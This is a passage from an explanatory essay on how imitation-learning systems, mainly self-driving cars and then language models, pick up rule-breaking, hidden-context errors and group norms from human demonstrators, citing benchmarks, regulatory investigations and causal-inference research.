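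The corrected model may also have become too cautious. On straight roads, the best version braked in 38.7% of its decisions, compared with about 30% for the other two rule-trained versions. The score did not reward reaching the destination, and the model was tested on stored images and never drove, so it is unclear how well a car using it would get through traffic.

Planners, which choose a car's path and speed, can break rules without having learned from a bad example. Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues (2026), in *TrafficSignBench*, tested 17 of them on 34 traffic signs in a simulator. Some tests tempted the planner with a forbidden road that was shorter than the lawful one. To pass, the car had to obey the sign and reach its destination:

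| Planner | How it works | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| IDM (five versions) | Fixed formula for following other cars | 7.2% to 9.0% |
| PPO | Trial and error | 3.2% |
| CaRL | Trial and error | 2.9% |
| PlanT-2 | Imitation | 5.9% |
| PlanT-2 after further training | Imitation of lawful driving | 72.3% |

The low scores aren't surprising, because none of the standard planners had explicit access to the rules. Among these planners, CaRL scored highest on a conventional measure of driving but lowest on the joint test of obeying the sign and arriving. A planner can therefore score well on conventional measures and still have serious problems following rules.

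Smirnova and colleagues made examples of lawful driving by adding hard limits to existing planners, such as forced braking before a stop line. They trained PlanT-2 to imitate the best drives that obeyed the sign and reached the destination, and also gave it the identity of each sign. In the final tests, PlanT-2 obeyed the sign 96.6% of the time. In most of its remaining failures, the car obeyed the sign but never reached its destination.

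Removing the signs' identities from the input cut the pass rate on a smaller set of tests from 72.8% to 15.4%. Imitation can therefore teach rules well if the demonstrators obey them and the learner knows which rule applies. The planners received the signs as data, so the tests don't show how well a car would recognize signs with its cameras.

A third possible cause is a lack of examples. In *RedLight-VLA*, Sudhakar, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) trained a model on real driving records, in which hard braking made up about 1.5% of frames and starting from rest about 2.8%. Mistakes in such rare situations hardly affect the average error that training reduces, so the team gave braking and starting up to 15 times the usual weight. The model also had to predict the colour of the traffic light and the position of the stop line.

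With both changes, the predicted path crossed the line at a red light in 6.8% of cases, down from 7.3%. Unnecessary stops at green rose from 3.2% to 3.9%. Sudhakar and colleagues give no margins of error, so the improvement at red lights may be due to chance.

The measure includes only cases in which the recorded driver stayed behind the line, so these red-light errors aren't direct copies. Other drivers who crossed could still have influenced the model during training. The model's reading of the light's colour matched that of the car's perception system in about 94% of cases, so poor recognition doesn't fully explain the errors, though the match doesn't show that the model used the colour to choose its path.

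### Violations by cars on public roads

In 2022, Tesla recalled cars because its software let them roll through some stop signs. Tesla had programmed this feature, so the cars hadn't learned it from human drivers.

FSD now relies on a neural network that, according to Tesla, learns to "imitate high quality and safe driving from humans". Tesla says the network's understanding of traffic rules emerges from this learning. How well the network learns the rules therefore depends on which human driving counts as high quality.

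In a hypothetical set of 100 recordings at a stop sign, 80 show a rolling stop and 20 show a full stop. Reviewers discard recordings with harsh braking or near misses, which removes 8 rolling stops and 2 full stops. Rolling stops still make up 72 of the remaining 90, or 80%, so selecting good drivers doesn't necessarily remove the violation. The company would have to select for full stops directly, or give each full stop four times the weight of a rolling stop to make the two kinds count equally.

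In October 2025, the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation (PE25012) of FSD in about 2.88 million vehicles. NHTSA (2025) counted 58 reported incidents, including 14 crashes or fires, with 23 injuries in all. The most common reports were of cars entering junctions against a red light or moving into lanes for oncoming traffic.

In some incidents, the car stopped completely at a red light before driving on. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action. This could mean that the system misread those particular lights, though it could also have learned a local habit. The regulator is examining whether FSD detects signals correctly and gives drivers enough warning. The document that opened the investigation doesn't identify imitation as the cause.

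In a letter of 3 December 2025, NHTSA (2025) asked Tesla for more information. By then the number of cases had risen to 80, according to EVMagz. The agency gave Tesla five more weeks to reply, until 23 February 2026 (CBT News, *Tesla gets extension in federal probe of Full Self-Driving violations*). In March 2026, it stepped up a separate FSD investigation, which concerned poor visibility and had begun in 2024 (FOX 13 Seattle, *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*, 2026).

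Tests in Belgium point more clearly to a fault in how the car determined the speed limit. Claims Journal's *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026) reports that Johanna.be, which campaigns for pedestrian and cyclist safety, tested the car over about 400 km in three days in July 2026. The car averaged 44 km/h on the 30 km/h sections around Brussels. *Tesla FSD épinglé par un test belge* (Tessier, 2026) reports that it exceeded the limit on 55% of those sections.

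The screen showed that the car had recognised the 30 km/h signs, yet it often displayed a limit of 50 km/h. The car may have averaged 44 km/h because it was keeping below 50, or because it was copying drivers who ignore a limit of 30. The tests don't show which explanation is right. If the car also speeds on sections where the displayed limit is correct, a wrong limit can't be the full explanation, so a comparison with those sections would help.

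The car also tried to overtake cyclists on streets where this is illegal. It may have learned this from drivers or failed to recognise what kind of street it was on. Johanna.be also found that the car was cautious and courteous around pedestrians and cyclists, often giving way to them. The system had therefore learned to be considerate in some situations, but it did not reliably follow the rules.

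Driving systems also have trouble with speed limits that apply only at certain times. The University of Queensland (2026) described a 100-day trial in which FSD drove smoothly much of the time but had difficulty with road markings and school-zone limits. NHTSA (2026) is considering a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in active school zones. Human drivers also speed there, so the cars may be imitating them, but the cars may also fail to work out whether the lower limit is in force. Neither source shows that imitation is the cause.

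The evidence that cars on the road have learned to break rules from people is therefore weaker than their behaviour might suggest. It would be surprising if imitation had no such effect, but to measure it in a commercial system, researchers would need the system's training records and would need to know what the car detected during each violation.

### Local custom or the letter of the law

Some rule-breaking is intentional. Tesla has asked European regulators to let FSD exceed the detected speed limit in some cases to keep pace with other traffic. France has cited speeding as a reason to oppose the system, according to EVwire.

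Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has moved towards more assertive driving. A taxi can be assertive without breaking rules, for example by promptly taking its turn at a four-way stop. If it waits until every other car has gone, it can confuse the drivers around it.

The main argument for following custom is that it makes a car predictable. If everyone rolls through a stop sign, the driver behind a self-driving car may expect it to do the same and run into it when it stops. On a fast road, a car that keeps to the limit may cause others to brake and overtake. Drivers also rely on customs that no law spells out, such as how large a gap is enough to merge into.

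Tesla supports its request with evidence that FSD is safe overall. In North America, cars using FSD had 40% to 69% fewer major collisions, depending on road type, than Teslas driven manually with active safety features. However, Tesla acknowledges that it could not control for traffic density, weather or time of day, and a person supervised FSD throughout. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of speed, so FSD could be safer because it never gets distracted, and could be safer still if it kept to the speed limit.

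One argument for strict compliance is that a limit of 30 km/h often exists to protect pedestrians and cyclists, whom Tesla's comparison with the median speed of traffic leaves out. A car at 44 km/h has more than twice the kinetic energy of one at 30, because energy rises with the square of speed. If pedestrians expect cars to drive at the limit, a speeding car is also unpredictable to them, even if it matches the speed of every other car on the road.

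Automated cars could also reinforce the custom of speeding by following it. One car has little effect on the median speed, but a large fleet that matches the median helps keep it there. If the fleet kept to the speed limit, the drivers behind would often have to slow down too, and the custom might change.

A spokesperson for the Flemish transport ministry told reporters that the driver of a car with FSD "remains 100% responsible". A driver could therefore be liable for a speed that the software set. A driverless taxi has no driver to choose the speed or take the blame.

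Following custom seems most reasonable where the law leaves several options open, such as when to merge or how to show that another car may go first. It is harder to defend where the car saves time and people outside it bear the risk. At the stop sign, the taxi can be both lawful and predictable by braking early and gently, so that the driver behind can see it is going to stop.

There are exceptions, such as when a lorry is close behind and braking sharply to a lower limit may be dangerous. But these depend on the immediate situation, and they don't justify speeding in general just because other people do.

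### Learning conventions through self-play

Cornelisse and Vinitsky developed a method that lets a car learn human conventions while it drives to its own destination. The method builds on self-play, in which one policy controls every vehicle in a simulated scene and improves through trial and error.

Self-play can produce skilled drivers with strange habits that would be dangerous around people. If all the cars are copies of one another, they have no reason to prefer the left side of the road to the right, as long as they all choose the same one. They may also drive very close together, because each has learned to expect the others to react quickly.

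The researchers therefore trained a clone on 30 minutes of recorded driving and used it as a reference during self-play. The policy $\pi$ learns to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(o_t,a_t) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\tau(\cdot \mid o_t)\,\Vert\,\pi(\cdot \mid o_t)\big)\Big]$$

Here $o_t$ is what the car observes, $a_t$ its action and $r$ its reward, which is 1 for reaching the destination and 0 otherwise. A car that collides or leaves the road drops out of the scene. $\tau$ is the clone, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's probabilities are from the clone's:

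$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tau \,\Vert\, \pi) = \sum_a \tau(a)\log\frac{\tau(a)}{\pi(a)}$$

The difference is zero when the policy and the clone agree, and it grows quickly when the policy almost never does something that the clone does often. $\lambda$ sets the weight of this difference, and a value of 0.06 worked well.

In one test, each policy controlled a single car in 10,000 new scenes, while all the other vehicles replayed recorded driving:

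| Training | Reached the destination | Left the road | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning alone | 44.0% | 19.1% | 14.4% |
| Self-play alone | 67.4% | 7.0% | 27.3% |
| Self-play with the human reference | 76.3% | 9.3% | 14.7% |

Cars without the reference collided in 8.9% of cases when they drove among copies of themselves, and three times as often among the recorded drivers. This supports the argument for predictability, because the cars were skilled but didn't share the conventions of the traffic around them. The reference halved their collisions with recorded drivers, but it did no better than cloning on this measure. The recorded cars couldn't react, so the test doesn't show how people would have responded.

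The data aren't a good sample of bystanders' habits either. They came from the autonomous vehicles that recorded the scenes, because those vehicles' positions were recorded more accurately than those of the surrounding cars. A clone trained on the surrounding cars reached the destination in 48.4% of scenes, and one trained on the recording vehicles did so in 73.1%, when each controlled a recording vehicle. Learning the conventions of ordinary traffic this way would require better tracking.

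The policy avoided many of the reference's mistakes. It left the road in 2% to 4% of the training scenes, while replaying the recorded actions sent over 12% of cars off the road. Self-play can correct this kind of error because a car that leaves the road can't earn the reward. But the policy left the road more often as $\lambda$ increased, so it still copied some bad actions.

A rolling stop is different because the car can still reach its destination. Cornelisse and Vinitsky deliberately left road rules out of the reward and relied on the human reference to supply them. If the reference rolls through stop signs, nothing in the reward discourages the policy from doing the same.

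Adding a penalty helps, but it can't remove the violation completely. Suppose the taxi makes a single choice between stopping and rolling through, the reference rolls through 80% of the time, and $\lambda$ is 0.06. The formula then gives these results:

| Penalty for rolling through | How often the taxi rolls through |
|---|---|
| 0 | 80% |
| 0.1 | 40% |
| 1 | 4.7% |

Even with a penalty as large as the reward for the whole journey, the taxi still rolls through about one stop sign in 21. No finite penalty brings the rate to zero, because $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ becomes infinite if the policy rules out something the reference does. The designer could instead remove rolling stops from the reference before self-play begins. The taxi could then still learn from human drivers how to merge and how much room to leave, but the reference would no longer pull it towards rolling through stop signs.

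## What goes wrong when the person observed had a different role or knew more?

A rolling stop is wrong for both the person who makes it and the taxi, so a designer can simply remove it from the training data. Other actions were right for the people who took them but would be wrong for the taxi. The ambulance crew had permission to pass a red light, and the commuter could see past the parked van. Both facts are hidden context, because the taxi's records contain the actions but not the facts that justified them.

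### Averaging over a fact that the learner can't see

Suppose the road behind the van is clear 70% of the time. Commuters look, pull out if it is clear and wait if it isn't. These situations all look the same to the taxi, so an accurate clone pulls out 70% of the time, whether or not the road is clear. It therefore pulls out into traffic 21% of the time (0.7 × 0.3), which no commuter ever did. A sensible driver with the taxi's view would creep forward until they could see the road. The commuters never needed to creep, so the records may not contain the right action.

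*Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation* (2026) describes a system that learned whether to accept or reject patients by imitating an expert who knew which patients would arrive later. The learned policy had to decide without that knowledge, which lowered its performance however well it learned, and more records don't solve this problem. A good performer can therefore be a poor model for a student who sees less, as *Racing the Clock* (2026) notes. According to *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), the student needs either more sensors or a robust response of its own, such as creeping forward.

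Engineers who train robots in simulation often train the teacher too, so they can change it. *RAIL* (2026) does this to produce teachers that a student with fewer sensors can imitate. This approach isn't available when learning from bystanders, such as commuters, because engineers can't retrain them.

A hidden role has the same effect. Suppose emergency vehicles account for 2% of approaches to a red light and drive through 90% of the time, while other vehicles do so 1% of the time. A learner that can't tell them apart sees a single population, which runs red lights at a rate of

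$$0.02 \times 0.90 + 0.98 \times 0.01 = 0.0278$$

The taxi then runs 2.8% of red lights, nearly three times the rate of ordinary drivers.

### The taxi that takes itself for an ambulance

Things can get worse if the taxi uses a sequence model, which predicts each action from everything that came before. After an observed vehicle runs a red light, the model should assign a probability of 0.018/0.0278, or 65%, that it is an emergency vehicle. The chance that it runs the next light is then 0.65 × 0.90 + 0.35 × 0.01, or 59%. Both figures are correct for an observed vehicle.

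When the model drives, however, the history contains its own actions. If it happens to run one red light, it draws the same conclusion about itself:

| Red lights run so far, out of those met | Belief that it is an emergency vehicle | Chance of running the next one |
|---|---|---|
| None met yet | 2% | 2.8% |
| 1 of 1 | 65% | 59% |
| 2 of 2 | 99% | 89% |

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls this error a self-delusion. It would be hard to spot in a fleet's statistics, because the average rate stays at 2.8% at every light. Over a long drive, though, about one taxi in fifty settles into driving like an ambulance, while the rest drive like ordinary cars.

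The simplest example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, so a model trained on recordings of the expert learns that the opened box always holds the prize. If the model then has to choose without information about where the prize is, it picks at random and predicts with certainty that the box it picked holds the prize, although the actual chance is one half.

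The expert's choice is evidence about the boxes because the position of the prize caused it. The model's own choice had no such cause. Ortega and colleagues therefore treat the model's actions as interventions, written $\mathrm{do}(a)$, which carry no information about what came before them. The two ways of updating are

$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

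$$P(\theta \mid \mathrm{do}(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

where $\theta$ is the hidden fact, $a$ the action and $o$ what the learner observes afterwards. The second line leaves out $P(a \mid \theta)$, so the learner draws no conclusion from having acted but can still learn from what happens next.

In a hypothetical case, other cars make room for 95% of emergency vehicles that enter on red and for 5% of other vehicles that do so. The taxi runs a red light and nobody makes room. With the remedy, the probability it assigns to being an emergency vehicle falls from 2% to 0.1%. Without the remedy, that probability falls from 65% to about 9%, which is still more than four times the initial 2%.

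Ortega and colleagues also simulated a gambling machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows the best arm chooses it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. The imitator doesn't know which arm is best. In two of three runs, an imitator that treated its own choices as evidence of which arm was best settled on a wrong arm. In one of those runs, it pulled that arm 19 times in 20, though it won only five times.

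This happens because the imitator treats its own choice of an arm as evidence that the arm is best. Each choice multiplies the odds that the arm is best, compared with any other arm, by 0.6/0.1 = 6. A loss multiplies them by 0.25/0.75 = 1/3, so the odds double every time the imitator pulls an arm and loses. When it treated its choices as interventions, a loss cut the odds to a third, and in all three runs it ended up mostly on the best arm. Three runs of each kind illustrate the effect but don't measure how often it occurs.

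The same error could make a chatbot repeat a false statement after a user has corrected it, because it treats its own earlier words as evidence. Retraining a model on its own output as if people had produced it would reinforce the mistake. A self-driving taxi company would run the same risk if it mixed its fleet's journeys with those of human drivers in its training data.

Treating actions as interventions stops the escalation, but the taxi still runs 2.8% of red lights because its model isn't told that it is a taxi. Adding that information would bring the rate down to the 1% of ordinary drivers only if the training records also label the vehicles that were on emergency calls, because the model otherwise has nothing to connect the word "taxi" with.

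### Learning the remedy from recordings

A model can learn to treat its actions as interventions if an expert is available during training. In what Ortega and colleagues call counterfactual teaching, the model predicts the expert's next action and then takes one of its own. The expert, who knows the hidden fact, says what they would have done at that point. Training penalises the model if it gave that action a low probability. The model then continues from its own action.

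A learner can't ask bystanders what they would have done in its situation. If a taxi learning from a recording of an ambulance stops where the ambulance drove on, the recording doesn't show what the crew would have done after stopping. Switching to a recording of a vehicle that stopped doesn't help, because that vehicle may have had a different role from the ambulance. Even a collection of every possible journey would have this problem. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues considered the problem unsolved and expected a solution to need assumptions about the hidden facts.

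Later methods do better when the learner can practise. In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) proved that learners that practise during training can recover from early mistakes. Learners that train only on stored records tend to repeat their last action. In several simulated control tasks, access to the history helped learners that practised to identify the hidden context, but made those trained only on records perform worse. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) also found that imitation with practice worked better than imitation from stored records.

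*Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (2022) trains a separate model to infer the hidden fact, first from recordings of the expert and then from the learner's own experience. In theory, the learner's policy converges to the expert's. This method suits facts about the world that a careful driver soon discovers, such as how slippery the road is. A taxi doesn't need to learn its role by experiment, because its designer already knows it.

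### When extra information misleads

A learner can go wrong even if its records contain every relevant fact. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, give the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network trained on images that include the dashboard can predict braking very well from the light, but it fails on the road because it doesn't brake until the light is on. A network trained on images without the dashboard has to learn to brake in response to a pedestrian ahead, and drives better.

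This error is known as causal confusion. The learner mistakes something that merely accompanies the demonstrator's action for its cause. De Haan and colleagues point to earlier results from a realistic video game, in which two versions of the same driving network differed only in whether they saw the car's past positions:

| Measure | With past positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting new recordings (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
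| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The version that predicted human driving better drove worse. The ranges overlap, but all three measures of driving point the same way.

A taxi that learns by watching ambulances could make a similar mistake. Cars pull aside when an ambulance approaches a red light, so the taxi might learn that a clearing lane means "go". It would then run the red light whenever cars ahead pulled aside for an ambulance behind it. The taxi could learn this wrong cue even if the records included the siren.

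To remedy this, De Haan and colleagues used experiments to find out which features matter. Any subset of the features could contain the true causes, and the 30 features they used for the video game Pong have over a billion subsets. They therefore trained a single network that can act on any subset. They then compared subsets either by asking the expert about situations where different subsets led to different actions, or by letting the network act and recording its score.

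In two simple control tasks, the second way found the true causes within tens of attempts. In Pong, where de Haan and colleagues had displayed the previous action as a number on the screen, the network used the ball and paddles and ignored the number. Asking the expert didn't work in the video games. The researchers had added the misleading features in these tests themselves, so the method is still unproven on natural ones. A taxi would have to run the comparison in a simulator, because a network that acts on the wrong features is dangerous in traffic.

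Other fixes draw on different kinds of evidence. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) varies the starting conditions to identify features that don't influence the expert. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where people look. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) deals with imitators that repeat the previous action, and needs no practice. But *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) points out that each case has needed its own fix, and that nobody has shown that a fix for one case works in another. Inferring a reward first doesn't avoid the problem either. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) reports causal confusion in rewards learned from people's preferences, even with many comparisons.

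### When imitation works despite hidden causes

Some hidden causes are harmless. A commuter may brake early because a driving instructor once insisted on it. The taxi can't observe that history, but it can safely copy the braking because the instructor doesn't affect how the braking turns out today.

Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, worked out exactly when a hidden cause does harm. They use causal diagrams, in which an arrow runs from each cause to its effects. In their main example, a drone films a motorway from above, and four quantities matter:

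- $Z$ is the speed and position of a car and of the car in front. The drone records it.
- $L$ is the tail light of the car in front, which the drone can't see.
- $X$ is the following driver's acceleration, which the drone records.
- $Y$ is how well the drive goes, which nobody records.

Arrows run from $Z$ and $L$ to $X$, because the driver reacts to both. They also run from $Z$, $L$ and $X$ to $Y$, because all three affect the result.

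In a simplified version, every quantity is 0 or 1. The driver should accelerate exactly when $Z$ and $L$ are equal. The driver sees both and always chooses correctly, which earns a reward of 1. The drone sees only $Z$, and whatever its value, the driver accelerates half the time. A perfect clone therefore accelerates at random and earns 0.5 on average.

Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim proved that imitation can be guaranteed from the diagram alone if and only if the learner observes some set of quantities $\mathbf{Z}$ for which

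$$(Y \perp X \mid \mathbf{Z}) \ \text{ in the diagram without the arrows that leave } X$$

Once those arrows are gone, any remaining connection between action and result must come from a shared cause. The condition requires the observed set to block every such connection. If it does, the learner should copy the probability of each action given that set. On the motorway, the tail light connects $X$ and $Y$, but the drone can't see it, so the condition fails. If the light, like the instructor's lesson, influenced the driver but not the result, cloning from $Z$ would work.

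Being on call creates a harmful connection of the same kind, because it makes a crew more likely to pass a red light and also makes passing it a better choice. However, the theorem guarantees only that the learner matches the demonstrators by the demonstrators' standards, so this condition would not be enough for a taxi with different duties.

The diagram can also show which information to ignore. In a simulated test based on the motorway example, the drone also recorded whether a car on the left braked. That car responded to the tail light and the weather. The weather also affected the result, but the tail light no longer did so directly. An imitator that used only $Z$ nearly matched the expert's distribution of results, with a difference of 0.0018, while one that also used the left-hand car's braking was off by 0.2937.

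The extra information did harm because the left car's braking has two possible causes. If that car brakes while the tail light is off, the weather is probably the cause. Among recordings in which the left car braked, the driver's speed is therefore linked to the weather through the tail light. The imitator sees neither the tail light nor the weather, so it can't reproduce the link.

If no suitable set exists, imitation may still be possible when everything the action does to the result passes through something the learner can observe, here called $S$. The learner then looks for a policy that produces the recorded frequencies of $S$:

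$$\sum_x \pi(x)\,P(s \mid \mathrm{do}(x)) = P(s)$$

Suppose all that matters in a merge is whether the car leaves a comfortable gap, and 70% of recorded drivers leave one. If braking early produces such a gap 90% of the time and braking late 50%, a taxi matches the drivers' rate by braking early half the time. In a test with images of digits, this kind of matching was off by 0.0634, compared with 0.1900 for cloning.

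These results depend on a correct diagram, which can't be worked out from the recordings because they don't show whether an unseen light mattered. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) instead assumes a general structure that distinguishes facts only the expert sees, like the road behind the van, from disturbances nobody sees, like a gust of wind. Its method uses earlier parts of each recording to separate real influences on the expert from coincidences, and it beat earlier causal methods in simulated control tasks.

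In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026) extended the diagram approach to much longer tasks. In their tests, every method that ignored hidden causes learned nothing useful, while the causal methods sometimes did better than the expert. They chose test environments with hidden causes, so the results don't show how often ordinary imitation fails elsewhere.

### Helping someone without wanting what they want

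Even if the taxi has all the context it needs and correctly infers what someone wants, adopting that goal can be a mistake. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) imagine a robot that watches a person in the morning and infers that the person wants coffee. The robot should help the person get coffee, but "we don't want the robot to want coffee".

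The inferred reward function describes what is good from the person's position. If the robot adopts it unchanged, it will try to get coffee for itself. Likewise, a taxi that adopted the commuter's reward function would drive itself to the commuter's office.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues avoid this by modelling the situation as a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, which depends on the state, both players' actions and the human's preferences $\theta$. Only the human knows $\theta$. The robot's goal, fixed from the start, is to maximise the human's reward. Watching the human changes the robot's estimate of $\theta$, and therefore how it should help. For example, if the robot learns that someone wants coffee, it makes them a cup.

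The ambulance crew, for example, wants to reach a patient quickly. A taxi that adopted this goal would run the red light, while one with the goal of helping the crew would pull over.

But the game has only one human, so it doesn't represent a junction with many people. The taxi works for its passenger, so it needs the passenger's preferences to do its task, and everyone else's only to judge how its driving affects them. The theory doesn't include a way to weigh the passenger's preferences against everyone else's.

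The game also shows why teaching can be worth a small loss to the person. In one of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' examples, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth 0.52 to the person and a staple 0.48, so someone acting alone would make two paperclips. If the robot considered all preferences equally likely beforehand, it would respond by making 90 paperclips, worth 46.8, when 50 of each would have been worth 50. By making one of each, the person would lose 0.04 but could show the robot that they value the two about equally.

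*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a faster way to solve such games. In its larger problems, too, the best human strategy involved teaching. The commuter has no such reason to give up even 0.04 for the taxi.

### Norms that depend on the situation

Most norms apply only in certain situations, and a learner that misses the situation can get the norm backwards. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Context-Sensitive Norm Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework for Norm-Compliant Autonomous Agents*, give each norm its own reward function $R_k$ and learn when it applies. In state $s$ and context $c$, the agent can plan with the combined reward

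$$\sum_{k=0}^{K} \phi_k(s,c)\,R_k(s)$$

The weights $\phi_k$ add up to 1 and measure how important each norm is at that moment. $R_0$ is the reward for the task itself. The context covers facts outside the agent's control that change which norms apply, such as the weather.

Keeping context separate from the state also saves computing time. Ten yes-or-no facts produce 1,024 possible contexts, and adding them to the state multiplies the computation for a planning step by about a million. With the new method, computation grows only in proportion to the number of norms.

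In one simulation, a supply car followed a marathon runner. It had to go to a supply point if the runner was resting there and keep away if the runner was only passing. With a single supply point, all four methods tested learned to help. The new method also always kept away when it should, but two of the three older ones didn't learn to. With five supply points, the only older method fast enough to compare also did worse than the new one at helping. In a second simulation, with a waiter at a party, both methods learned to serve five guests.

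The same design could represent role-specific norms if the context included the vehicle's role and whether it was on call. The taxi could then learn that an ambulance on call doesn't have to stop at a red light, while still stopping at red lights itself. But Guo and colleagues assume that all the experts obey the norms and that the learner observes the relevant context.

Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018), in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, tested what happens without the second assumption. Their simulated robot was supposed to provide care if a person's most recent signal gave consent, and stop if that signal withdrew consent. The person signaled only occasionally, and the robot's state included the current signal but not earlier ones. In 500 trials, inverse reinforcement learning led to the wrong action in 30% to 70% of time steps, even though the demonstrator always followed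 the norm.

Adding the person's current wishes to the state would solve this case. Kasenberg and colleagues reply that a designer who knows which part of the past to record almost knows the norm already. They prefer to infer rules in a formal language that can refer to earlier events, and to build the necessary memory from the rule itself. They concede that their method also needs a list of relevant facts, such as "consent given". For the taxi, someone might have to think of including a police officer's signal from a minute ago.

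### Whose norms should the learner adopt?

Different groups also have different norms. In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) trained agents on the behaviour of 300 adults in the United States, of whom 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino. Participants played a game in which they had a minute to make as many onion soups as possible. A second cook had to walk further for onions and called for help. Participants could pass this cook an onion, but doing so took time. They didn't know that a computer controlled the other cook.

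In the first round, Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup and White participants shared 0.14. Oliveira and colleagues then used inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward function for each group. In these functions, if an onion in one's own pot is worth 1, the other cook having an onion is worth 0.27 for the Latino group and 0.08 for the White group.

These values carried over to a different task, in which an agent with a regular income could give money to a poorer one. The agent with the Latino group's values gave more often. The researchers had replaced "has an onion" with "has money" by hand, and didn't check whether people from the two groups differ in the same way when giving money.

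The experiment shows that an agent can learn an average difference between groups, but it is weaker evidence that the difference is cultural. Women made up 78% of the White participants and 52% of the Latino participants, and Oliveira and colleagues report that gender and political leaning also influenced behaviour. Participants also lost no money by sharing.

The groups' averages also differed by only 0.10, far less than the variation within each group (standard deviations of 0.28 and 0.21), so a machine that guessed someone's group and applied the group's average would often misjudge that person.

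Oliveira and colleagues argue that AI should adapt to the community where it operates, because a single set of values doesn't suit everyone. This seems right for many driving customs, such as who goes first in a narrow street. A taxi that followed its home city's customs in another city would confuse people there.

Oliveira and colleagues warn that a learner that adopts a group's values can also adopt its prejudices. If drivers in one district stop less often for pedestrians from a certain minority, a reward function fitted to their behaviour will put less weight on those pedestrians' safety. Oliveira and colleagues suggest filtering what the system learns from and what it does. Such a filter needs a standard from outside the observed behaviour, for example the law.

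The members of a group may also disagree. Hsiung, Rosen and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Reward Functions from a Combination of Demonstration and Evaluative Feedback*, suggest that a robot might ask people to resolve the disagreement. Asking is more practical for a company planning a taxi service than for a taxi already at the junction.

Even people who agree on norms may expect different things of different members of their group, and the human drivers at the junction have a different role from the driverless taxi. Their driving shows what they allow themselves. They may tolerate a neighbour's rolling stop but object to the same conduct from a company's fleet. To learn the norms for its own role, the taxi would need evidence of what people expect of it, such as licence conditions, complaints and the reactions of other road users.

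## What do language models take over from the people whose records they learn from?

A language model starts out much like the taxi watching traffic. In the first phase of its training, called pretraining, it learns to predict the next token in books, news articles, program code and forum discussions. The people who wrote these texts wanted to inform, sell, complain or win an argument, and few of them were thinking of a machine. Pretraining is therefore behavioural cloning in which the actions are words, and it reduces the usual cloning loss:

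$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log P(x_{t+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_t)$$

Here $x_{t+1}$ is the token the writer put next. The model has to match the writer even if the sentence is false or cruel.

A language model avoids one of the taxi's difficulties, because text records the writer's actions in full and the model can produce the same tokens. The other differences remain. Some writers are incompetent or dishonest, some write from a position the model doesn't hold, and nearly all had seen things they didn't write down.

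### A mixture of possible writers

Imagine an online discussion of the stop sign in which driving instructors write 20% of the posts, hurried commuters 70% and ambulance crews 10%. Among posts that begin "At that sign I always", the next word is "stop" in 95% of those by instructors, 20% of those by commuters and 30% of those by crews. With no other clue about the writer, the best prediction gives "stop" a probability of 36%, which matches none of the three groups.

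Now let the post mention "my pupils" first. If half of the instructors' posts do this and only one in 200 of the others, the writer is an instructor with a probability of 96%, and the probability of "stop" rises to 92%. In general, the best prediction is

$$P(x_{t+1}\mid x_{\le t}) = \sum_k P(k\mid x_{\le t})\,P_k(x_{t+1}\mid x_{\le t})$$

where $x_{\le t}$ is the text so far, $k$ runs over the possible writers and $P_k$ is how writer $k$ would continue. The weight $P(k\mid x_{\le t})$ grows when the text is typical of that writer. A real network contains no list of writers, but to predict well it has to arrive at roughly the same probabilities.

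In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) tested this idea on an artificial encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of claims, a third believed another set, and the rest believed both sets, contradictions included. Each of the 10,000 articles listed ten claims that its author believed, with no label for the author's type. Andreas trained a small network to predict these articles token by token.

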